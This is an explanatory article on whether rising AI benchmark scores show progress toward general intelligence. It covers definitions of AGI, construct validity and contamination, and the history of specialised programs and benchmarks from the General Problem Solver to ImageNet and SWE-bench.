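# Does benchmark progress in AI show movement toward general intelligence?

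## What it takes to infer general intelligence from a test score

Researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Scores on mathematics, programming and science benchmarks have risen steeply. Many people see this rise as progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can learn and solve problems across a wide and open-ended range of tasks at about human level or above. Researchers have no agreed test for AGI, and they disagree about how much the scores show.

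In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Astra had also scored 99.9% in one testing set-up and 62.7% in another on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize, which makes the test, called the result meaningful progress but wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

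Part of the disagreement is about what AGI means. OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google defines it as a system at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare such definitions in *Pathways to AGI* and point out that none specifies whether to compare the system with the best human at each task, a random person or some average. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A program that could do most office work after enormous training, but learned a new card game more slowly than a child, would come close to meeting OpenAI's definition and fail ARC Prize's.

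The remaining disagreement is about how much anyone can justifiably infer about a system from its test score.

### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) uses as its example MNIST, a 1998 benchmark of handwritten digits that has all the usual parts. Each item is a small grey image of a digit, and the task is to name the digit, from 0 to 9. Developers train their models on one portion of the images and test them only on the rest, the held-out test set, so a model that had merely memorised its training images would do badly. The metric, the rule that turns answers into a number, is accuracy, the share of images that the model labels correctly. A public leaderboard ranks the models by accuracy. Current methods reach about 99.87%. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores are so near the ceiling that they no longer distinguish the best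 systems.

Large language models fit this scheme less well. They learn to predict the next word in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and can then attempt many different benchmarks, often without special training for any of them. This breadth is a large part of why people connect their scores with general intelligence. But the training text may also include the test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination, so nobody can simply assume that the items were held out of training.

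### Two meanings of strong and weak AI

Arguments about AGI often use the phrases "strong AI" and "weak AI", which have two separate meanings. The older meaning comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), where each phrase names a view of what a running program amounts to, not a kind of machine. Weak AI is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because it lets researchers state and test hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, that it literally understands, and that its program explains how human understanding works. Searle had no objection to weak AI.

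In common use, "weak" or "narrow" AI means a system for particular tasks, and "strong AI" means a system with human-level general intelligence. Goertzel (2007) recalled that he, an AI researcher and early advocate of AGI, took the term "narrow AI" from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's opposite term was "strong AI", but Goertzel preferred "AGI" because it kept the concept separate from Searle's idea of strong AI, according to CogSci Summaries, a site that condenses research papers.

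Whether a system is narrow or general is a separate question from Searle's, which is whether it has a mind. Searle's main target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man storms out of a restaurant after his hamburger arrives burnt, it could answer that he hadn't eaten it. The program was very narrow, but its admirers made the strong claim that it literally understood the story. Conversely, a machine might do every job that people do without having a mind. Benchmarks bear fairly directly on whether a system is narrow or general, but their bearing on whether it has a mind is much less clear.

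### Five steps from a score to intelligence

Suppose that a model scores 95% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems that take several steps of basic arithmetic. Someone might draw any of five conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

1. The model solved 95% of these particular problems (performance on the items).
2. It would solve about 95% of new problems of the same kind (fresh items).
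3. It can reason mathematically (a named ability).
4. It can learn and solve problems across a wide and open-ended range of tasks (general ability).
5. It understands what it is doing, as a person does (intelligence in the full sense).

Every step requires assumptions beyond the score itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M and assumptions A together imply an inference I. Their examples infer from one benchmark to similar benchmarks, and then to a whole task such as image classification. The same reasoning can be extended to general intelligence, but it requires stronger assumptions. Each later section tests particular steps. For instance, audits and controlled experiments mainly provide evidence about the step to new test items, while correlations between benchmarks provide evidence about the step to general ability.

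A score can misrepresent how well a model did on the test items. The answer key may contain mistakes, or the scoring rule may be too strict. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which can count a correct answer as wrong if it is in an unexpected format. The score also depends on the harness, the software around the model that controls what it sees, remembers and may do. For example, the model in the original GSM8K work had a calculator, and a model without one faces a somewhat different test.

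The move to fresh items is the one that statistics covers best. For a model f and n test problems, the score corresponds to an average error,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a problem, yᵢ its correct answer and ℓ a rule that gives 0 for a right response and 1 for a wrong one. A score of 95% is an average error of 0.05. The quantity of interest is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over all the problems that the same source could have produced. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together allow the first to stand in for the second. The test problems must be independent of the model, which contamination violates. They must be independent draws from a single distribution. And there must be enough of them: at a score of 95%, sampling error alone is roughly four points either way on 100 problems, and a little over one point on 1,000. Only 16.0% of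 the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

GSM8K does not clearly meet the first condition. When researchers tested models on a new set of similar questions, performance dropped significantly, and Bean and colleagues say contamination is the probable cause. The drop lowers the estimate of how well the models can solve such problems, but it does not show that they lack the ability entirely.

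Saying that a model can reason mathematically is a larger claim, and the one most people care about. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that users want to know whether a system can do mathematics well enough to file their taxes or teach their children, and that they care about a particular test score only as a sign of that. GSM8K's creators attribute the difficulty of its problems to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a score could rise because a model reads better. The choice of problems can also mislead. Bean and colleagues mention the AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success there may not carry over to problems with large, awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of grade-school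 mathematics, but find the interpretation unclear when it extends from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult problems. That score is much better evidence of mathematical ability than any score on grade-school sums. But it is still evidence about problems of a certain form, and inferring ability in mathematics as a whole from it needs separate support.

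The gap between mathematics and general ability is wider still, because a system's skill and its generality are different things. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, takes up Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, an extreme case of superhuman but narrow ability, which far exceeds people in some applications and falls far below them in others. Schneider uses the idea to argue against the assumption that AI must progress in a line from narrow systems to human-level ones and then beyond.

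Whether high scores in many fields would be enough to infer general intelligence depends on how it is defined. If it means competence across a broad range of tasks, each new field of success is direct evidence. The Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas holds something like this view. He told Musser that AGI arrived with language models, because people can ask them to do an open-ended range of things. If general intelligence means efficient learning, the same scores are weaker evidence. François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC tests, argued in 2019 that developers can produce skill at a task with enough data or narrow optimisation, and a developer could do so for one field after another. Fletcher and Khan similarly treat benchmarks, however many there are, as probably necessary but insufficient evidence for AGI, because most set well-specified problems while general intelligence also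 has to cope with conflicting goals and partial information. Still, a long and varied list of high scores is surely better evidence than a short one.

The last step, inferring understanding, differs in kind from the earlier ones. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but produces perfect Chinese answers by following rules for manipulating symbols, and concluded that no program is sufficient for understanding. The answers in his example are already perfect, so if his argument works, no test score can establish understanding. Those who reject it think the right performance, or the right organisation behind it, would be enough, so for them the inference depends mostly on the earlier steps.

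### Construct validity and predictive validity

Psychologists faced these difficulties long before AI researchers did. A personality questionnaire produces a score, but no one can observe personality directly to check whether the score is right. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) developed the committee's most difficult idea, construct validity.

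Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts performance outside the test. To check it, Cronbach and Meehl note, researchers give the test, obtain an independent measure of the outcome for the same subjects, and compute the correlation between the two. For a mathematics benchmark, they might test thirty models, have accountants mark tax returns prepared by the same models, and correlate the marks with the benchmark scores.

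Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept its makers say it measures. No single result can settle how valid a test is, so the argument needs several kinds of evidence. The items should cover the important parts of the concept. Scores should correlate strongly with scores on other tests of the same ability and weakly with scores on tests of different abilities. When a model fails, the cause should be faulty reasoning rather than trouble with the answer format.

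A test can be valid for predicting performance without being a valid measure of a concept. Kearns found that the size of a language model predicts its scores so strongly that statistical estimates of "capability" tend to become stand-ins for size. A mathematics score might therefore predict how well a model prepares tax returns only because larger models do better at both. An employer could still make good use of that score without learning anything about mathematical reasoning. But prediction is not enough to support a claim about general intelligence, because that claim is about the concept itself.

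Test makers have often been vague about what their tests measure. Of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. The review covered conference papers up to 2024, so it misses tests that companies released without peer review, and practice may have improved since. Still, "reasoning" was among the most common things these benchmarks set out to measure, and general intelligence is harder to define.

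### When one step fails

Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span can stop the crossing while the others still stand. A failure at one step therefore does not refute the earlier ones. For example, if Searle is right about understanding, a model that solves new mathematics problems can still solve them, and may have general ability in every sense that matters to an employer. An early failure does more damage, because a score explained by contamination cannot support any later step. Even then, other evidence may support the stronger claims.

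When a test score does not support a broad claim, it may still support a narrower one. ImageNet, long the main measure of progress in computer vision, tests how well models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed intact. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the rankings largely carry over to other image tests, though the exact error rates do not do so reliably, and that rankings are enough for tracking engineering progress. Movement toward general intelligence also involves comparing earlier and later systems, so benchmarks could reveal it even if no single score measured how far any system had come. However, the ranking would have to hold well beyond one family of tasks, and ImageNet can only show that it holds for images.

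## The historical record: from general problem solving to specialised programs

The founders of AI wanted machines that could solve every kind of problem, and at first they tried to build them directly. Most of their successors built programs for one task at a time. More than once, experts thought a task required general intelligence, and then a specialised machine mastered it. Anyone who infers general ability from a high benchmark score today relies on a similar judgement about what the task requires.

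### The early aim

The computer was general from the start. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out much of its theory in the 1930s, observed that one universal machine could do the work of all the others. The Stanford AI researcher Nils Nilsson (2008) quotes him in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. Whether anyone could write an equally general program was an open question.

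In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In his sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, so a machine with a single talent would fail. Turing also suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. Nilsson still considered this idea promising in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010).

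The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 grant proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College (Bender, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The project rested on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In 1957 Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, said in a talk that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Open Philanthropy (2016) notes that Simon gave no explicit timeline, but interprets the remark as a sign that he expected highly general systems within a few decades.

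### The General Problem Solver

Simon, Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw had already built one of the first working AI programs, the Logic Theorist. In August 1956 it proved a theorem from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. But all its methods were specific to logic. In 1957 the three began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), which kept the procedure for solving problems separate from the description of any particular problem. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, explain its main method, means-ends analysis, with the example of someone in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California:

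1. Compare the present situation with the goal and find the most important difference. Here it is a distance of more than 2,000 miles.
2. Choose the action that would reduce this difference most, which is to take a flight.
3. If something prevents that action, treat the obstacle as a new problem and start again from step 1. The traveller is not at the airport and has no ticket, so the program looks for ways to get to the airport and buy one.
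4. Carry out the action once nothing prevents it, and repeat until no difference remains.

GPS could apply the same procedure to logic or puzzles instead of travel if it were given a different list of situations and actions. Newell and Simon took the method from transcripts of people thinking aloud as they solved problems, because they wanted a theory of human thought as well as a capable program.

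The transcripts also showed where GPS differed from people. One puzzle asks the solver to replace letters with digits so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. A person who is told that D is 5 sees at once that T must be 0, because 5 + 5 ends in 0. People solving this puzzle often relied on small pieces of knowledge like this one, and much less on measuring their distance from the goal. GPS also needed a programmer to formulate each problem. In the travel example, someone has to decide that location, money and tickets matter and that the colour of the traveller's coat does not. Laird and Rosenbloom call this choice a key insight in solving any problem, and GPS never made it. Some of its apparent generality therefore came from the people who set up its problems.

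### Why researchers narrowed the aim

General methods also worked less well as problems grew. If a program has ten possible actions at each step, a six-step solution is one of a million sequences, and a twelve-step solution is one of a trillion. Researchers called this the combinatorial explosion. Rules of thumb can reduce the search, but good ones usually depend on knowledge of the particular subject. In *Routes to the Summit*, Nilsson recalls critics pointing out that the early successes had all come in "limited" domains.

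Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. His report, published in 1973, divided it into automation, computer studies of the brain, and the attempt to connect the two by building general-purpose robots. Lighthill was most disappointed with the robots, and he blamed the combinatorial explosion for much of the failure of general programs. He thought work on automation should be judged like any other kind of automation, which in effect meant by its usefulness. Defenders of the field could point to working programs, such as one that answered NASA scientists' questions about Moon rocks, but it relied on a single database with a fixed format.

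According to the history site Brewminate, the British and American governments stopped funding undirected AI research in 1974, in response to the Lighthill report and pressure from the US Congress. The report probably had little influence in America, where the military was the main funder of AI. In 1969, Congress had already restricted military research money to projects with a direct military purpose.

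Meanwhile, specialised programs were succeeding. DENDRAL, which a Stanford team began in 1965, worked out the structure of organic molecules from measurements of their fragments. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Both were expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge, typically written as if-then rules. In a blinded evaluation published in 1979, infectious-disease specialists judged 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% of those by five Stanford faculty members.

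MYCIN's builders had prepared it for the cases in that evaluation. McCarthy later wrote that if a doctor told MYCIN a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestine, it would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died from loss of fluid long before then. MYCIN could not detect this problem because it had no general knowledge of patients, time or death. Its score was good evidence that it could prescribe for the infections it covered, but very poor evidence that it understood medicine.

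Expert systems grew partly out of research on the general programs they displaced. Two of DENDRAL's developers, Bruce Buchanan and Edward Feigenbaum, took the idea of encoding knowledge as rules from lectures that Newell gave at Stanford in 1967. In the 1970s Newell's group tried to build a large rule-based system that people could teach by instruction alone. No version could take general instructions, and Newell called the project "a first-class failure". But the project led to a widely used programming language for expert systems, and one of its members, John McDermott, later built R1, a program that configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation.

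Some researchers continued to work on generality. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer. Lenat expected to need a couple of million general facts, but he later raised the estimate to about 200 million. When Nilsson wrote his history, Cyc had more than five million, and Nilsson reports that it still failed on some reasoning problems that people find easy.

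Funding for AI fell again in the late 1980s, in what researchers call an AI winter, and many of them turned to more modest goals. They worked on helping people rather than replacing them, and added "bits of intelligence here and there" to larger software systems. Researchers also changed goals because the tools they had developed were useful elsewhere. In the mountaineering story, many climbers leave the mountain to use their equipment on problems in biology, business and defence.

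### Newell's complaint and Nilsson's forecast

Newell (1973), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, worried about a similar scattering of effort in experimental psychology. Asked to comment on the papers at a symposium, he praised nearly all of them but doubted that they added up to anything. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as the way people recall lists, and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether the mind works in series or in parallel. He could not convince himself that thirty more years of such work, adding another hundred phenomena and forty more questions, would produce a science of the mind. One of his remedies was to build a single program that could perform many mental tasks. He spent much of his later career on such a system, Soar, according to Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015).

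Newell was writing about experiments on people and did not claim that AI had the same fault, but his argument also applies to benchmarks. A hundred programs that each excelled at a different benchmark would not show how to combine their abilities in one system, and they might share nothing that a researcher could build on.

Two decades later, Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described how AI had moved from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", his term for those highly competent in one limited area. He also thought the field was starting to return to general programs, which he predicted would use performance programs as tools, much as people do. Using a calculator does not make an accountant any less generally intelligent.

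In 2005 Nilsson proposed measuring progress toward human-level AI with what he called the employment test, which tracks the fraction of paid jobs that machines can perform acceptably. The idea resembles OpenAI's later definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work. However, a thousand separate programs, each built for one job, would raise the fraction as much as one program that could learn a thousand jobs. Nilsson argued for general-purpose, "educable" systems that people could teach to do any of these jobs, but the fraction alone would not show whether anyone had built one.

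### Chess as a test case

Researchers chose chess because it seemed to require much of human intelligence. Newell started designing a chess program in the mid-1950s because people regarded chess as a difficult form of thought. In 1958 he, Shaw and Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Their program imitated human players. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, the three men built it to study the mind, not to show how clever computers could be.

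The programs that eventually won instead listed their legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, their own answers to those, and so on to a certain depth. They scored each final position on features such as the pieces left and the safety of the king. Then they worked backwards, taking the highest score wherever it was their turn and the lowest wherever it was the opponent's. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead three moves by each player produces about 35⁶, or 1.8 billion, lines of play. A technique called alpha-beta pruning skips lines that cannot affect the choice, and in the best case leaves fewer than 100,000. Even with pruning, playing strength depends heavily on speed.

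IBM's Deep Blue ran this kind of search on 480 purpose-built chess chips and examined up to about 200 million positions a second. It lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, although Kasparov said afterwards that he had sensed "a new kind of intelligence across the table". In May 1997 it beat him by 3½ games to 2½.

Even before the second match, AI researchers were debating what Deep Blue showed. In *Challenge Problems for Artificial Intelligence* (Selman, Brooks and colleagues, 1996), Bart Selman considered Deep Blue a model of how a concrete challenge can focus research. He concluded that efficient brute-force search can do far better than sophisticated rules of thumb, a lesson he said many AI researchers might not like. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected that chess programs played "not at all like humans". He suggested building one that did, then testing it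 on the board game Go, where he thought tree search would be hopeless.

McCarthy made the best-known objection in *AI as Sport*, a 1997 article in *Science*. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it breeds quickly and reveals general laws. McCarthy wrote that chess research had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated on breeding flies to race. That would have produced some science, but mostly "very fast fruit flies". Chess programs needed far more computation than human players did, and McCarthy took this difference as a measure of how little researchers understood about intelligence.

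Deep Blue could not play draughts or plan a journey, and its method offered no obvious way to learn either. McCarthy's complaint about it therefore doesn't depend on a shifting definition of thought, unlike the reactions described by the historian Pamela McCorduck. Wikipedia's *AI effect* quotes her observation that whenever a computer learned to do something new, critics would say "that's not thinking". The early researchers had reasoned that people need general intelligence to play chess well, so a machine would need it too. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play well without it, even if people cannot.

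### Watson after *Jeopardy!*

IBM's next famous machine, Watson, seemed much closer to general intelligence because it worked with language. In February 2011 it defeated two champions of *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show whose clues cover almost any subject and often involve wordplay. Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each with more than a hundred techniques, and used past *Jeopardy!* questions to learn how much weight to give each score. It pressed the buzzer only when its confidence in an answer was high enough.

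In a video made before the broadcast, IBM promoted Watson as a system that could be "applied to all sorts of applications in the world". Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, quotes the video in *AGI Progress Report* and says that some people took Watson for a more powerful kind of AI than it was. After the win, IBM marketed Watson to businesses, especially in medicine. In 2011 the health insurer WellPoint agreed to use it to suggest treatments. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project, according to University of Texas auditors, and ended it without putting the system into clinical use. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business.

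*Jeopardy!* covers a huge range of subjects but only one form of problem, a clue with one short answer that someone has usually written down somewhere. IBM's customers needed help with a different form. A cancer patient, for example, has a long and untidy medical record, and the evidence about treatment may conflict. It is easy to mistake breadth of subject matter for breadth of ability, both on *Jeopardy!* and on any benchmark that asks short questions about many fields.

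### The AGI community

By the 1990s, few researchers would say openly that they wanted to build a general thinking machine. Ben Goertzel told Musser that people thought you were a "nutcase" if you mentioned it. In the following decade, Goertzel and others who still had this aim formed a community around the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). They held their first workshop in 2006 and their first full conference in 2008. Goertzel also chaired an institute devoted to AGI. Nilsson reports that the institute explained on one of its websites that the word "general" distinguished its work from mainstream research on very specialised systems.

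The community had a clearer idea of what was wrong with specialised AI than of how to measure success in building general systems. One proposal was the coffee test of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make coffee in any randomly chosen home. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* discusses this test in connection with the community's "AGI Roadmap" and treats it as a special case of Nilsson's employment test. Members working on a roadmap could not agree on precise measures of progress, so they adopted Nilsson's goal of general systems that can learn human jobs as the best they could agree on.

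### In defence of narrowing

AI's goals had been vague for decades, and specialised tasks helped to make them concrete. Selman observed that it had been hard to tell whether a given piece of work brought AI any closer to its ultimate goals, and hoped that well-defined challenges would provide benchmarks. A claim to have built a general problem solver is hard to refute, but anyone can check whether a program transcribes speech more accurately than last year's, as government-run evaluations did. Specialised programs were also useful in practice. R1 configured real orders, and route planners and spam filters have since helped far more people than the General Problem Solver did.

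Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, went further and rejected human-level AI as a goal. They argued that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds, and that "there is no shortage of humans" to supply human thought. Nilsson answered that curiosity about the brain and the wish to replace costly workers would keep researchers pursuing the goal anyway. His answer doesn't show that specialised work was a poor way to reach it.

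The transformer, the network design behind most modern language models, suggests that specialised work could be a good way to develop general tools. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for machine translation, a narrow and measurable task, and used translation benchmarks to show how well it worked. But nobody could have told from the translation scores alone that this design would be so widely useful when earlier record-breaking systems had not been. Brooks had also warned in 1996 that a field whose funders expect steady, incremental progress may abandon approaches that would perform worse for years before they performed better. We can't tell from the historical record how many such approaches researchers gave up.

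### Do language models fit Nilsson's forecast?

General-purpose language models broadly fit Nilsson's picture of a general program with specialised ones as its tools. One model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, and Musser notes that today's models can call on other computational modules where they are weak. In a 2023 essay, the computer scientist Peter Norvig and Agüera y Arcas, the Google executive who dates AGI to the first language models, pointed out that such models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Deep Blue and Watson are therefore imperfect precedents for doubting language models. Deep Blue's victory meant little beyond chess because the machine could do nothing else, whereas a language model can do many kinds of task.

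Nilsson also expected the tools to supply most of the specialist skill, but language models do much specialist work themselves, after training on enormous amounts of text. Joscha Bach, another early member of the AGI community, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, and would learn much better than people do from much less reading. His standard is stricter than Nilsson's, since people also need years of education before they can do most jobs.

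Nilsson insisted that a general system be able to learn on the job. In 1996 he challenged researchers to build an office robot that would run errands for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming, and would learn tasks its programmers had not anticipated. A language model's score on a fixed set of questions doesn't show whether it meets that condition, because such a test measures what the model can already do and not how easily people could teach it something new.

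## How task metrics were sharpened

Fixed test sets became standard in AI because funders needed to know whether their money was producing anything. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave leading laboratories large grants with few conditions. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers remember this as "patient money", and one describes the performance metric of those years as "Oh my God it does that?" *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces what followed, using archives, publication records and 45 interviews. DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to assess the research, so they judged it by how nervous a speaker looked and how the other grant holders reacted.

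### The common task method

Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its attraction for funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed to fund speech research through competitions, and his colleague Charles Wayne organised the first one in 1987. This way of organising research is the common task method, also known as the Common Task Framework:

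1. A sponsor fixes a task, such as turning recorded speech into text.
2. The sponsor gives every competitor the same training data, in this case recordings with correct transcripts.
3. The sponsor keeps other recordings back as test data.
4. Each program transcribes the test recordings, and a referee reduces its performance to one number.
5. The sponsor publishes a ranking by that number.

DARPA gave the winner the grant, and all competitors had to share their methods.

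Only two programs entered in 1987. One, from Carnegie Mellon University, used hand-written rules. The other, from the company BBN Technologies, used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recordings which sounds and words are likely to follow one another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's program won narrowly. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach beat the rules decisively, settling years of argument over which was better at transcription.

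The method also gave researchers much faster feedback. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe one of the program's datasets, TIMIT, in which 630 speakers each read ten sentences. The dataset came on a CD-ROM, split into training and test sets, so a laboratory could score its own system at any time. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour, and could keep improvements too small to notice in a demonstration.

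In return, they gave up much of earlier researchers' aim, which was to explain how people understand language. In Wayne's competition, an explanation counted only if it helped a program get more words right.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate. The referee lines up the program's transcript with a correct one, using as few changes as possible, and calculates

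WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), D the number of deletions (missing words), I the number of insertions (extra words) and N the number of words in the correct transcript.

The TIMIT sentence "Don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that" has ten words. If a program transcribes it as "Ask me to carry an oily bag like that there", it has deleted "don't", substituted "bag" for "rag" and inserted "there", so its word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%.

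This formula gives every error the same weight. A program whose only error is dropping "don't", which turns a refusal into a request, scores the same 10% as one whose only error is changing "an" to "a", which nobody would misunderstand. Koch and Peterson report that people in the field acknowledged how crude such measures were, since they ignored meaning, idiom and the importance of a word in its sentence. But the measures were good enough to show which program made fewer errors.

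An average error rate can also hide large differences between speakers. About 70% of TIMIT's speakers were men and 92% were white, and Hardt and Recht note that early speech recognisers had significant demographic and racial biases. A program could have a low error rate on such a test and still work badly for many of its users.

### Handwriting and photographs

Researchers soon adopted the method without a sponsor. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), began collecting small datasets to compare his algorithms with other people's. Anyone could download the UCI collection and check a new method against published results. DARPA had chosen speech recognition because it wanted machines that could do it, but few people needed a program to sort irises. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) quotes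 the researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that "legions" of researchers had chased the best iris or mushroom classifier with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

MNIST, the handwritten-digit benchmark, let researchers compare methods more finely. On its leaderboard in February 1999, error rates ran from 12.0% for a simple linear method to 0.7% for the best neural network. In the original government data, US Census Bureau employees had written the training digits and high school students the test digits. MNIST's creators made the statistics cleaner by mixing the two groups, so that training and test images came from the same population, as the theory of fresh items requires. But this removed a harder and more interesting test of whether a program that had learned from one group's handwriting could read the other's.

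ImageNet applied the method on a much larger scale. Its creators collected photographs from the web and hired about 49,000 online workers to label them. From 2010 to 2017 an annual competition used 1,000 of its categories. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a program's five guesses matched the official label. Five guesses seemed fairer than one because a photograph often shows several things. About a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label.

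Freiesleben and Zezulka show that this rule can give odd results. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" count as correct because one of them matches the label. Five sensible guesses that don't include the label count as an error, even if two are other kinds of schnauzer and another is "street sign" for a dog sitting on a street.

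In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points. Its design closely resembled that of LeNet, a 1989 network, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters compared with LeNet's 10,000, and its makers trained it on graphics chips designed for video games. The result persuaded much of the field that neural networks would keep improving as they grew larger and trained on more data. The best top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

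ImageNet let researchers measure the effect of a single design change on a varied set of pictures. But the goal was narrower than in 1966, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked a group of students to build "a significant portion of a visual system" over one summer. A program could win at ImageNet classification by naming one object, without working out how the things in the picture related to one another. The categories were also uneven. Hardt and Recht counted 118 breeds of dog but only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

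### Language tasks, exams and software

Later benchmarks recovered some of the lost breadth by combining many tasks. GLUE (2018) and its harder successor SuperGLUE (2019) each averaged a model's scores on several language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Both were designed to reward systems that could use knowledge of language across tasks. This was closer to the founders' aim than a test of transcription alone, but the average didn't show which tasks a model could do.

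MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to physics, extended the approach to exams. A computer can mark such questions instantly and without dispute, and people can sit the same test. But multiple choice doesn't test whether a model can compose an answer or identify a question that makes no sense. MMLU also departed from the common task method, because developers no longer trained their models on the same data. A higher score could therefore reflect a better method, more data or test questions in the training data.

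Software benchmarks brought back open-ended answers. SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a model a real program and a user's report of a problem with it. The model edits the code, and automatic tests then check whether the problem is gone and the rest of the program still works. Any solution that passes the tests counts, so the model doesn't have to match a fixed string of words. The task resembles paid work much more than an exam does. However, someone has already decided what needs fixing, and the tests do not check whether another programmer could understand the new code.

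Each of these designs made scores easier to compare by leaving something out. But the later ones covered far more of what people do, so the history as a whole was not a move away from generality.

### Can a finite dataset test a general ability?

Raji and colleagues object to treating broad collections such as ImageNet and GLUE as tests of general ability. They compare these collections to a museum that the Muppet Grover visits in a *Sesame Street* picture book. The museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms are arbitrary, including a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors.

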